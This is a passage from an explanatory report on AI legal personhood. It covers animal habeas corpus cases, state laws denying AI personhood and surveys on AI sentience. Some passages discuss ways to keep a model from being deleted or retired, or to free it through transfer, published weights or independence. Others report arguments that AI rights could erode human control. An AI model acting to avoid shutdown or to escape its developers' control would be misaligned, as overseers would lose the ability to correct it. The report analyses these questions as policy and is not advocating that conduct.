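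Pennsylvania's judges were blunter, cancelling the oral argument about five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo and deciding the appeal in a few pages. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, called the elephants "chattels" (items of property) and adopted the trial judge's ruling in full. That ruling had cited the lack of support in other states, which shows how a long series of defeats makes the next petition easier to reject.

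| Animals | Filed | Latest ruling | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy, New York | December 2013 | Appeals court, 2014; review refused, 2015 | Chimpanzees cannot bear duties |
| Kiko, New York | December 2013 | Appeals court, 2015; review refused, 2015 | A transfer is not a release |
| Hercules and Leo, New York | December 2013 | Appeal dismissed, 2014 | The writ is for persons; no automatic right to appeal |
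| Hercules and Leo, second petition | Early 2015 | Trial court, 29 July 2015 | The ruling on Tommy was binding |
| Tommy and Kiko, later petitions | 2015 and 2016 | Appeals court, 2017; review refused, 2018 | Nothing new enough to justify another petition; chimpanzees are not persons |
| Three elephants, Connecticut | November 2017 | Appeals court, 2019 | The writ was never meant for animals |
| Happy, New York | October 2018 | Top court, 14 June 2022 | The writ protects human beings |
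| Five elephants, Colorado | Mid-2023 | Top court, 21 January 2025 | The statute covers only human beings |
| Seven chimpanzees, Michigan | 2023 | Appeals court, 17 October 2025; review refused, 17 July 2026 | Animals are property under the common law |
| Mari and Vaigai, Hawaii | 31 October 2023 | Appeals court, 28 January 2026; top court yet to rule | Elephants are not "persons" |
| Five elephants, Pennsylvania | 2025 | Appeals court, 5 October 2026 | Elephants are not "persons" |

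A petition for elephants at the Fresno zoo in California, filed in 2022, also failed.

Hawaii is the Project's best remaining chance. The state's Supreme Court heard the case of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, on 9 November 2026. Jake Davis, for the Project, asked the justices only to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free (Angarone, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, 2026). The city's lawyer replied that even this would fundamentally alter the law on animal welfare (blooloop, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*, 2026). The court had not ruled by early December. If the elephants win, it will be the first time an American court has opened habeas corpus to a non-human. A lawyer for an AI system could then cite the ruling against the view that only humans qualify,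 but would still have to show that the system shares the traits that mattered to the justices.

### Cecilia and Estrellita

Two courts in South America have been more receptive. Cecilia, a chimpanzee, lived alone at the zoo in Mendoza, Argentina, after her companions died. An association of animal-rights lawyers filed a habeas petition for her. On 3 November 2016, Judge María Alejandra Mauricio declared her a non-human subject of rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. Cecilia arrived there in April 2017.

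Mauricio relied partly on the public's constitutional right to a healthy environment, a ground with no obvious use for software. Her ruling is more useful as an example of how a claim can win when the parties agree, since she didn't have to impose the move on a zoo that was determined to keep the animal. An AI developer could create similar conditions by supporting a petition to preserve a model it was about to retire. A ruling granting that petition would be a weak precedent against a developer that objected, but it would count as recognition and could come much sooner than a contested win.

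The Ecuadorian case began after officials seized Estrellita, a woolly monkey, in 2019 and sent her to a zoo. Ana Burbano, who had kept Estrellita at home for 18 years, filed a habeas petition to get her back, not knowing that she had already died. In January 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled that individual animals can have rights under the constitution's protection of nature, and that habeas corpus may sometimes be a suitable way to protect them. It found that the authorities had violated Estrellita's rights, but it also criticised the removal of wild animals from their habitat to be kept as pets, as Estrellita had been.

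Someone who sues to keep an AI companion could be similarly surprised. A judge who accepted that the companion had its own interests might conclude that years of serving one user had harmed those interests.

### Whales and a macaque in federal court

Lawyers have also sued on behalf of animals without using habeas corpus. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises to challenge the US Navy's use of a powerful sonar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the case. Judge William Fletcher wrote that the Constitution does not stop Congress from letting animals sue, since companies and ships already appear in court, but he found that none of the environmental statutes at issue did so. He added that if Congress wanted to take such an extraordinary step, it should say so plainly. Colorado's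 Supreme Court adapted that sentence when it rejected the elephants' petition 20 years later.

*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) applied the same rule to copyright. In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia took photographs of itself with a camera belonging to David Slater, a British photographer. PETA, an animal-rights group, sued Slater in 2015 as the macaque's next friend. PETA and Slater settled while the appeal was pending, but the Ninth Circuit ruled anyway. It followed *Cetacean* on the constitutional point, though the majority thought that decision was wrong, and held that the Copyright Act does not let animals sue. The judges also harshly criticized PETA, which they suspected of using the macaque for its own purposes.

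The two cases leave it to Congress to decide whether AI systems can sue in federal court. A statute could let an AI agent sue over its own contracts, for example, and *Cetacean* suggests that the Constitution would not forbid it. Without such a statute, a judge would probably conclude that Congress had not allowed the suit. The whales' lawyers could also point to physical harm from sonar, whereas a lawyer for an AI system would first have to persuade the judge that anything had injured it.

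### Does an AI that accepts duties have a better case?

The Albany court ruled against Tommy on the grounds that legal persons have duties as well as rights. The court reasoned that a chimpanzee cannot bear duties, because nobody can hold it legally accountable for what it does, and so cannot have the rights that go with them.

Babies and people in comas cannot bear duties either, yet a court would hear a habeas petition for them. Fahey made this point in 2018, and he argued again in his 2026 brief that the right to liberty does not depend on the ability to bear duties. The majority in Happy's case answered that the human species can accept duties and that animals can do so "neither individually nor collectively". This answer protects babies only because they are human, so the capacity for duties explains very little, and the rule in effect limits the writ to humans.

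Michigan's appeals court also tied rights to duties, citing the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could not make covenants with animals because animals do not understand our speech. Welch criticized this reasoning in her dissent in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). She cited philosophers who had told the court that no classical social contract theorist derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. Locke, for instance, thought people had natural rights before any society existed. She also noted that Hobbes's logic would exclude many human beings.

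An AI system fits Hobbes's description of a contracting party far better than a chimpanzee does. It can read an agreement, negotiate the terms, explain what they require and usually do what it has promised. Luna, the AI agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, already hires people. If a judge repeated the Michigan court's words in an AI case, the system's lawyer could answer that their client understands speech and is willing to accept legal obligations.

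Accountability is harder to show, because an AI system, like Solum's imaginary trustee, has no money or freedom for a court to take. It is also unclear whether a contract that one copy of a model agrees to would bind the other copies, or the same model after its developer retrains it. An employer can pressure a human employee to break a promise, but cannot erase the employee's commitment to it, as a developer might by retraining a model.

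Possible solutions to these problems include a fund to pay damages and a registered identity for each agent. A sufficiently reliable AI system with both could meet the duties objection as courts have stated it. But these solutions resemble the A-corp and Delaware's AIC, and they support the kind of personhood that companies have. Companies accept duties without gaining any right to personal liberty, so meeting the duties objection would not by itself entitle an AI system to habeas corpus.

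An AI system would also have lost in Colorado and Pennsylvania, where the courts relied on the meaning of "person" in a statute and did not need the argument about duties. A judge who rejected a chimpanzee's claim because it could not accept duties would probably also reject a claim from an AI system that could accept them, because the system is not human.

### The writ for humans and the role of legislatures

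The rule that habeas corpus is for humans is a bigger obstacle for AI systems than for apes, because the Project can at least invite judges to notice that apes resemble humans. Welch's dissent describes Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical laboratory who had learned sign language. When a visiting researcher asked for his name, Bruno signed "key out", and he kept signing "out" until the researcher told him it was impossible.

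A chatbot could make the same plea far more eloquently but would persuade far fewer people. Bruno's trainers had taught him signs, but he also had a body and was kept in a cage, where his life was visibly worse than it was outside. A chatbot's lawyer would have little to show a judge besides the plea, which, as Solum warned, is easy to program.

Almost every court has also told the Project to take its case to the legislature. Hiraoka (2026), writing for Hawaii's appeals court in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, held that the state's habeas statute had replaced the common-law writ, so judges could not extend it on their own. Two other judges, who sympathised with the elephants, added that the legislature had already passed laws against animal cruelty and could pass more. The Project calls this an abdication. This objection has some force where the writ is still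 common law, since judges made that law, but much less where a statute defines who may apply.

No law protects AI systems the way cruelty laws protect animals. An advocate could argue that courts should step in because legislatures haven't. A judge could just as easily conclude that lawmakers saw nothing to protect, and would have strong evidence for this in states that have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood.

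### What "release" would mean for software

Kiko's first petition failed on the objection that habeas corpus ends a confinement, whereas a sanctuary is another form of confinement. Colorado's Supreme Court and Hawaii's appeals court both adopted this objection as an additional reason to refuse. It would be a serious problem for an AI system.

The Project can fairly reply that courts have used the writ to transfer people who weren't expected to live independently. As Jaffe noted, New York judges have long used it to decide who should have custody of a child, and once to return an incapacitated man from his daughter to his wife. A court can also recognise that a sanctuary would give elephants more freedom, since the Honolulu elephants have a 1.5-acre enclosure and might roam 6,400 acres in the wild.

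An AI system has no wild to return to. It exists as stored files, chiefly the numbers called weights that training produces, and it does nothing unless a computer runs them. A petitioner could ask for several things under the name of release:

- **Transfer:** the developer gives a copy to an independent body, which runs it on other servers. This is the closest match to a sanctuary and would meet the same objection as Kiko's. The developer would also still have the original unless the judge ordered its deletion.
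- **Publication:** the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. Nobody could then confine the system completely, but strangers could copy, alter or mistreat it, and no court could reverse the order.
- **Independence:** the system gets money and computing power, and nobody has authority over it. This is nearest to what release means for an adult human, and a judge would have to invent most of the legal arrangements.
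- **Preservation:** the developer must not delete or alter the system. This is what Seth Brunell wanted from OpenAI. It is an order against harm and leaves the system where it is.

Preservation is the request a court could most easily understand and enforce, which suggests that habeas corpus is the wrong procedure for the most realistic AI claim. A petitioner who used the writ would have to say which "body" the developer should bring before the judge. That would be harder than it was for Mari and Vaigai, two elephants in one enclosure, because a popular model may be running in thousands of copies in several states. The choice of court could also be disputed. Hercules and Leo were two chimpanzees on a single campus, and the lawyers in their case still spent part of their time arguing over which county should hear the petition.

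Estrellita died before anyone filed for her, so no court order could save her. If a developer switches off an AI system but keeps the weights, a court can still order it restored after a case lasting years. A judge could therefore refuse an emergency order against a shutdown and instead require the developer to keep the files until the case is over.

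## What do laws against AI personhood change?

Judges who refused to free chimpanzees and elephants often told the petitioners to ask the legislature. Four American states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have already passed exclusion laws, which keep AI systems from counting as legal persons, and at least eight others have considered similar bills. These laws took no rights away from AI systems, which had none, but they affect where someone would bring a claim for an AI system and could become the subject of an early test case.

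### Bans and definitions

| State | Bill | Became law | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | Signed 31 March 2022, in force 1 July 2022 | AI, nature, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 | April 2023 | A general definition of "person" that leaves AI out |
| Utah | House Bill 249 | Signed 20 March 2024, in force 1 May 2024 | No governmental entity may "grant" legal personhood to AI or "recognize" it |
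| Tennessee | Senate Bill 837 | April 2026 | "Person" in the state's code "does not include artificial intelligence" |

Idaho's law is House Bill 720, though some accounts cite an earlier version, House Bill 647. Representative Tammy Nichols introduced the earlier bill in February 2022. It would have denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably include companies. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022) lists that bill as dead. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes how Nichols returned to the committee on 1 March with House Bill 720, which specified "nonhuman" animals and protected companies and other entities that Idaho had recognised before July 2022. The House passed the new bill 50–17, the Senate passed it 30–5, and the governor signed it (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022).

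Utah's law is more thorough. Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) applies the ban to governmental entities, including courts, local councils, agencies that make rules or decide disputes, and the Legislature itself. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", so the ban covers the legal status of companies as well as that of human beings.

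North Dakota and Tennessee began with broader bills and narrowed them to definitions. According to Liebman, North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations and government bodies. Tennessee's original bill would have defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of *Homo sapiens*. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the Tennessee Senate replaced that text on 6 April 2026 with one sentence that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person".

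Defining "person" to exclude AI systems does less than banning AI personhood. Under Tennessee's definition, an AI system doesn't qualify when a state statute lets "any person" sue. But the definition doesn't apply when a judge is developing the common law, as Steven Wise wanted judges to do for chimpanzees, rather than interpreting the code. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), by Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, counts all four laws as bans. Liebman, in an article completed around the time Tennessee acted, counts only Idaho's and Utah's, which fits the laws' wording better. Still, a judge in North Dakota or Tennessee would probably take the definition as strong evidence of what legislators wanted.

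Even Utah's ban leaves room to argue about how many rights make something a legal person. At a committee hearing, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without giving it the rights of a person. An advocate could similarly argue that an AI system can have a right not to be deleted without being a legal person. That argument fits the view of Leibo and colleagues, who want to grant rights and duties separately, but a judge who shared Barbara Jaffe's "all-or-nothing" view would reject it.

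### From orangutans to chatbots

The Idaho and Utah laws were mainly a reaction to campaigns for animals and nature. Nichols told an Idaho Senate committee that the farming industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that animal personhood would interfere with its business. She admitted that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive".

Her three examples came from elsewhere, and Liebman checked them and found all of them wrong. No judge had ever ruled on the status of a tree in Georgia that supposedly owned itself and the house beside it. An orangutan was said to have kept her legal personhood when she moved from Argentina to Florida, but an Argentine appeals court had cancelled the ruling that granted it. Nobody in Texas appears to have proposed the workers' rights that robots at a planned brothel there were supposedly about to receive.

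Utah Representative Walt Brooks said the idea for the state's law against nonhuman personhood came from a constituent, and that he laughed at it at first. After reading about legal personhood online, he concluded that environmentalists were using it as a weapon, and cited a river in Brazil and the petition for Happy the elephant. The Nonhuman Rights Project lost Happy's case in New York, but the case helped produce the Utah law, which also covers AI.

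The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri repeat Utah's definitions and its list of eleven excluded categories, which puts AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. In Washington, state representative Hunter Abell introduced an exclusion bill in response to a November 2024 vote in Everett that had given legal rights to the Snohomish River three months earlier. Because the bills share so much text, a forecaster shouldn't count each one as an independent judgement about AI. Legislators who want such a law can also draft one quickly by copying an existing bill.

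Since 2025, most new bills have been about AI itself. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. They could not marry, own property or serve as company directors or managers. Owners and users would be responsible for harm their systems caused, and developers could be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not excuse any of them from liability. Missouri and Wisconsin have considered similar bills, and Wisconsin's, Assembly Bill 959, failed. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law.

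The sponsors give several reasons:

- **Religion:** Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, relies on the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. A Tennessee sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life", as quoted in Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).
- **Accountability:** Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, told SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI".
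- **Child safety:** Tennessee's sponsors cited teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots.
- **Human government:** Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces North Dakota's law to fears that digital systems would replace human government.

Dropping animals and rivers appears to have made the bills easier to pass. Across both chambers in Idaho and Utah, Republicans voted 162–5 for the laws and Democrats voted 34–3 against them. Tennessee's law, which covers only AI, passed by votes of 93–2 and 26–6, according to FastDemocracy. Many Democrats must have supported the bills in Tennessee and Oklahoma, given the lopsided House votes. In September 2026, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a Kentucky law that would deny AI personhood and prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026,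 *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes Camuel's concern that people might escape punishment by using AI to commit their crimes.

*Denying Personhood to AI*, a May 2026 report by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, gives the fullest count of bills against AI personhood, covering twelve states since 2022. Kentucky may now be the thirteenth. The team's summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, reports that the bills have nearly identical text, show signs of coordination between states and have met almost no organised opposition. Four had become law by September 2026, and Hoel and Aguirre still gave the number as "at least four" in November. Many state legislatures do not meet in the autumn, so more laws are most likely to pass in the first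 half of 2027.

### What the federal government has done

Federal politicians have mostly argued about whether states should regulate AI at all. In December 2025, an order by President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (PPC Land, *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*). The order did not mention personhood. In March 2026, the White House proposed a federal standard that would override state rules, after two earlier attempts to pass such a measure had failed (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

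A federal standard might leave most exclusion laws in place. Developers lose almost nothing when software is denied rights, so they have little reason to lobby against these laws. Ohio's bill is a more likely target because it would also require owners to supervise their systems and report serious accidents.

### What happens to a case

Seth Brunell's motions against OpenAI failed in Vermont for lack of standing. In Utah, a judge could have denied them simply by citing the state's law against AI personhood. A much better petition, with lawyers and expert witnesses, might be rejected there on the same ground. Utah and Idaho are therefore less likely than other states to produce a reasoned ruling on whether an AI system can be a person, and a petitioner could win there only if the court found a way around the statute or struck it down.

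Laws against AI personhood change the overall odds only slightly, because they mostly prevent something that judges were already unlikely to do. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of American decisions that found little support among judges for extending company-style personhood.

These laws also apply only within the states that pass them. Most leading AI developers are based in California, which has no such law, so a petitioner would often have good reasons to sue there. If a California court recognised an AI system as a person, Idaho's courts would not have to treat it as one for every purpose. Liebman points out that an Argentine ruling would not automatically give an animal rights in Florida, although Nichols feared that the orangutan would keep her status outside Argentina.

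Federal judges decide what "person" means in federal statutes and the US Constitution, regardless of state law. The general definition for federal statutes covers individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies, unless the context indicates otherwise. It does not mention AI. An AI system would also face the obstacle that stopped the whales and the macaque, which was that no statute let them sue. State law might still matter in federal court, because federal procedure often uses the law of the state where the court sits to decide whether a party can sue. A federal judge in Utah could therefore apply that state's ban on AI personhood.

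The four laws have almost no effect on indirect claims. Character.AI, for example, could have made its *Garcia* argument in Idaho despite that state's law. A forecaster who counts indirect claims can therefore largely ignore these laws.

AI-run companies are a harder case. Alexander and Caviola note that the exclusion laws do not address whether software can run a corporation, but Ohio's bill would void any appointment of an AI system as a manager. Idaho's law protects only entities that the state recognised before July 2022, so it might not protect a newer form such as Delaware's AIC.

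### Who could challenge an exclusion law?

On 29 January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project and Joel Ban, a Utah lawyer, sued Utah over its law. In the complaint, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued that legislators had tried to "mandate legal conclusions" and had taken over the judges' work of developing the common law. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to recognise any animal or AI system as a person. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had no standing and that the dispute was a political question, meaning one for elected politicians to settle.

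The trial court dismissed the suit on 8 May 2025, a little over three months after it began. Liebman reports that the judge found the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide, so the ruling did not settle whether the law is valid. A year later, The Regulatory Review still described the case as pending.

The Project struggled because the law had not yet harmed it in a specific way. No judge, for example, had rejected a petition it had filed for an elephant in Utah. Someone who filed a petition, lost because of the statute and then challenged the statute on appeal would have a more concrete dispute. For an AI system, though, even this approach is partly circular, because the petitioner must first persuade the court to hear a case on behalf of something the law does not treat as a person. A judge could avoid the constitutional question by finding, as in Brunell's case, that the human filer had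 no standing.

A business would be a stronger challenger. If Ohio passed its bill and voided a company's appointment of an AI manager, the company would have standing in its own right because it had lost money and the appointment. It could also pay for an appeal. Its lawyers would probably argue for the company's freedom to organise its affairs and say nothing about the AI system's interests, so the case would be an indirect claim.

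A person who wanted to marry a chatbot could also sue over Ohio's ban on marrying an AI. The injury would be the plaintiff's own, but the state could argue that striking down the ban would not help, because Ohio would still not register the marriage. Such a case would be easy to file and would get a lot of press coverage, but a forecaster would learn very little about AI rights from it.

### The case for the laws

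The most practical argument against AI personhood is that it could weaken accountability. Chesterman worried that the manufacturer of a self-driving car could pass the blame to a machine that owned nothing, and Air Canada has already tried to blame its chatbot. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, adds that courts rarely make a company's owners pay its debts, and that developers who were safe from lawsuits might release riskier products.

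A ban on personhood is an indirect way to solve that problem. Kalantry describes a more direct one, a California law that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously but leaves the question of personhood open. The laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee contain no comparable rule about who pays. Ohio's bill does, but it would let an injured person hold a parent company liable for breaches of the bill's new rules only in certain circumstances, such as when the parent had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary. That is not obviously tougher on developers than existing law.

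Child safety is a weaker reason for these laws. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every night is not likely to stop because a statute has changed the definition of "person". Smith, Caviola and Alexander call this justification "particularly tenuous" and suggest restricting children's access to chatbots instead. None of the four laws regulates how a company describes its product, which weakens the argument a defender could make that they discourage companies from presenting chatbots as persons rather than things.

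The argument that AI rights would weaken human control is more serious. An AI system that could own property and make contracts might accumulate wealth and influence while working without rest or pay. A developer could also make a million copies, and if each had a vote, whoever controlled the copying would decide elections. Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any right for AI would lead gradually to humans losing power, and they want natural persons to keep control of these systems. In Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), Nichols warned more bluntly of what happens "once the monster becomes the master".

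Alexander and Caviola acknowledge this risk but argue, like Arbel and colleagues, that legal status might also make AI agents easier to control by giving them something to lose. Nobody knows yet which effect would be larger. Supporters of a ban can reply that this uncertainty supports their position, because a legislature could grant rights later but would find it very difficult to take them back from AI systems that already owned companies and employed people. This seems to be the best argument for acting now, and it does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

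### The case against them

Critics reply that the bans could be hard to reverse as well. None of the laws or bills that Tony Rost examined in The Regulatory Review has an expiry date. He suggests making legislators renew such laws after ten years, or requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Either change would preserve most of what supporters want. Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies has an expiry date, although it would give AI agents far more freedom.

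These laws are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature can usually repeal them. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, has already urged Idaho to drop its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the status of companies run by AI. The main obstacle to repeal would be political, since few politicians will want to campaign for AI rights.

The objection is much stronger against bills that declare AI systems incapable of consciousness. Legislators can define "person" in their own code, but they cannot settle by vote whether a machine feels anything. Rost notes that legal definitions of death and intoxication rest on broad scientific agreement, which does not exist on AI consciousness. Under Ohio's bill, state law would declare an AI system nonsentient even if a lawyer had excellent new evidence that it could suffer. None of the four enacted laws makes such a declaration, and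 Tennessee's Senate removed the definition of "life" before passing its bill.

By contrast, Liebman thinks the hearings in Idaho and Utah, which included mistaken stories about trees and robots, give some reason to doubt that judges should leave personhood to legislators. The mistakes don't show that judges would do better, but an advocate for an AI system could cite them when asking a court in another state not to wait for its legislature.

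### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

European legislators considered the opposite policy before any American state passed an exclusion law. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on "electronic personality" for robots, asking whether their growing autonomy required a new legal category. The resolution was a nonbinding request to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, and the Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020, the Parliament said that new liability rules should start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. According to Alexander and colleagues, more recent official reports and declarations warn about the dangers of treating AI as if it were human.

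Saudi Arabia's announcement in October 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen had even less legal effect. Liebman notes that the government made the claim at a technology investment conference and never released any document to support it. Neither event would count as recognition under a carefully worded forecasting question, but a loosely worded one might have resolved "yes" because of the headlines.

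The European proposal and the newer American bills take opposite positions on AI personhood but have similar purposes. Members of the European Parliament thought that making a robot a legal person might help accident victims get compensation. Maynard wants to prevent the same status in Oklahoma because he thinks it would leave victims with nobody to sue.

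## What does the public believe about machine minds and AI rights?

In surveys, Americans are more divided over AI rights than the lopsided votes for laws against AI personhood might suggest. About one adult in six believes that sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, already exists. More than a third would give such a system legal rights, though far more would prefer that nobody build one. These beliefs are much more useful for forecasting legislation than for forecasting court filings or rulings.

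### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has tracked opinion since 2021 with its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, one in five American adults thought that some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The Sentience Institute found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated support for such rights in the survey's first wave.

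Belief in sentient AI did not grow in the next wave. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 17% of 1,099 adults surveyed in November and December 2024 said sentient robots or AIs existed, while 45% said they did not and 38% were unsure. The fall from one in five is small enough to be due to chance. Support for banning the development of sentient AI grew from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The institute ran another wave in 2025, according to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026).

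Pauketat and colleagues also asked the 2024 questions of 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. Although they chose its "representative sample" option, only 11% of this group thought sentient AI existed, and they showed less moral concern for AI in general. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained very little of the gap in moral concern, so researchers could not easily correct for it. Two other important surveys also used Prolific, so they may understate the public's concern for AI systems.

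### What would people give a sentient AI?

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked 1,061 American adults on Prolific to compare sentient AI with eight other groups. They told respondents to assume that AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain existed. When asked "how much should your country's legal system protect the welfare" of each group, on a scale from 0 to 100, respondents gave sentient AI an average of 50, animals 73 and the environment 85. The average for sentient AI was about twice the protection that respondents thought it had at the time.

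Respondents were less willing to grant sentient AI legal status. 33% accepted or leaned towards the view that sentient AI includes at least some "persons", and 35% thought it "should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases". Both figures were the lowest for any group. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to accept personhood for sentient AI, but views on its right to sue did not differ significantly by politics. Advocates might therefore meet less partisan resistance if they ask for the right to sue rather than personhood, though a judge may treat the two requests as the same.

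In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues looked more closely at which rights people had in mind. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults on Prolific and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things, such as pain, from a viewpoint of one's own. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation did not reveal the topic, so a special interest in machine minds probably does not explain who replied.

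Respondents imagined an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both the public and the researchers wanted it to be accountable for its actions, treat others well and behave honestly. More people agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give their pets. Autonomy and civil and political rights, such as free expression, citizenship and voting, had much less support. Support was also low for "computing rights", which include updates, access to energy and self-development, although 49% of the public agreed with these, compared with 35% of the researchers.

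People seem to want such a system to have many duties, some protection from mistreatment and little freedom. A petitioner who asked a court to stop a developer from harming a model would be closer to public opinion than one who sought its release through habeas corpus. The preference for duties over freedom also fits Delaware's draft AIC better than natural personhood.

### When do people expect machines to have experiences?

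In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers.

| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience | Public (median) | AI researchers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The medians don't show how strongly the public disagreed. A quarter put the chance that it would never happen at 70% or higher, and another quarter put that chance at 3% or lower.

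Respondents also said how confident they would have to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they gave it any moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%. Medians from different questions are only roughly comparable, but a typical respondent was very far below that threshold in 2024 and expected to still be slightly below it in 2100. A campaign that depended on persuading most people that a particular chatbot can feel would have to change public opinion a great deal.

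Opinion could change faster than these forecasts imply. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the capabilities on the list. When AI systems do these jobs well, people may conclude that the systems have subjective experience or that the jobs don't require it. These answers also date from 2024, when AI systems were far less capable than they are now.

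### How much depends on the wording?

Public estimates of when AI will be sentient depend on how the question is asked. The AIMS survey asks "If you had to guess, how many years from now" robots or AIs will be sentient, and Pauketat and colleagues summarise the public's expectation as two to five years. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the public's median year for a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience was 2050. The AIMS question asks for a single guess and assumes that AI will become sentient, which probably encourages earlier answers.

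Dreksler and colleagues also used two question formats in their survey. Some people gave a probability for each of three years, and their median for 2100 was 60%. Others gave a year for each of three probabilities, and their median year for a 90% chance was 2075. People given the second format could not answer "never". The two formats gave similar dates for a 50% chance, which suggests that such forecasts are more reliable near 50% than at high or low probabilities.

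Support for a ban varies even more.

| Proposal | Respondents | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the development of sentient AI | National sample, late 2024 (Pauketat and colleagues) | 66% |
| Ban the development of sentient AI | Prolific sample, late 2024 (Pauketat and colleagues) | 57% |
| Developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience | Prolific sample, May 2024 (Dreksler and colleagues) | 41% |
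| Governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience | Prolific sample, May 2024 (Dreksler and colleagues) | 31% |

The choice of sample accounts for nine points of the difference between the top and bottom rows. The answer scales also differ. AIMS percentages exclude people with no opinion, whereas 28% of the public in the other survey neither agreed nor disagreed with a government ban. Excluding them would raise support only to 43%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the wording. "Sentient AI" may sound more threatening than "AI systems with subjective experience", and some people who want developers to refrain do not want a government to force them.

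Uncertain respondents also affect the figures on rights. Martínez and Winter counted answers such as "it depends" and "insufficient knowledge" in their total but not as support. The 33% support they found for personhood may therefore be closer to the AIMS survey's 38% for legal rights than it appears, and neither figure means everyone else is opposed.

In 2023, 71% of AIMS respondents agreed that sentient AI deserved respect and 62% wanted to ban its development, so at least about a third must have held both views. Some of them may want a ban to prevent the suffering of a being that would deserve protection. Others may be afraid of sentient AI, since 59% of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. These figures do not distinguish between the two motives. The four state laws that exclude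 AI from personhood do little for either group, because they neither stop developers from building sentient AI nor protect it from mistreatment.

The largest gap is between these hypothetical systems and real products. A respondent who would give rights to sentient AI is assuming sentience, which a developer would dispute in court. An advocate would therefore be misusing the 38% figure by citing it to argue for rights for today's chatbots.

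These surveys are all American. Martínez and Winter cite earlier research in which only a minority of people in Japan, China and Thailand favoured any legal rights for robots. That research predates current chatbots, and many respondents would have pictured machines with bodies, so it is weak evidence of how people in those countries would view a claim on behalf of a chatbot.

### Does using a chatbot change what people believe?

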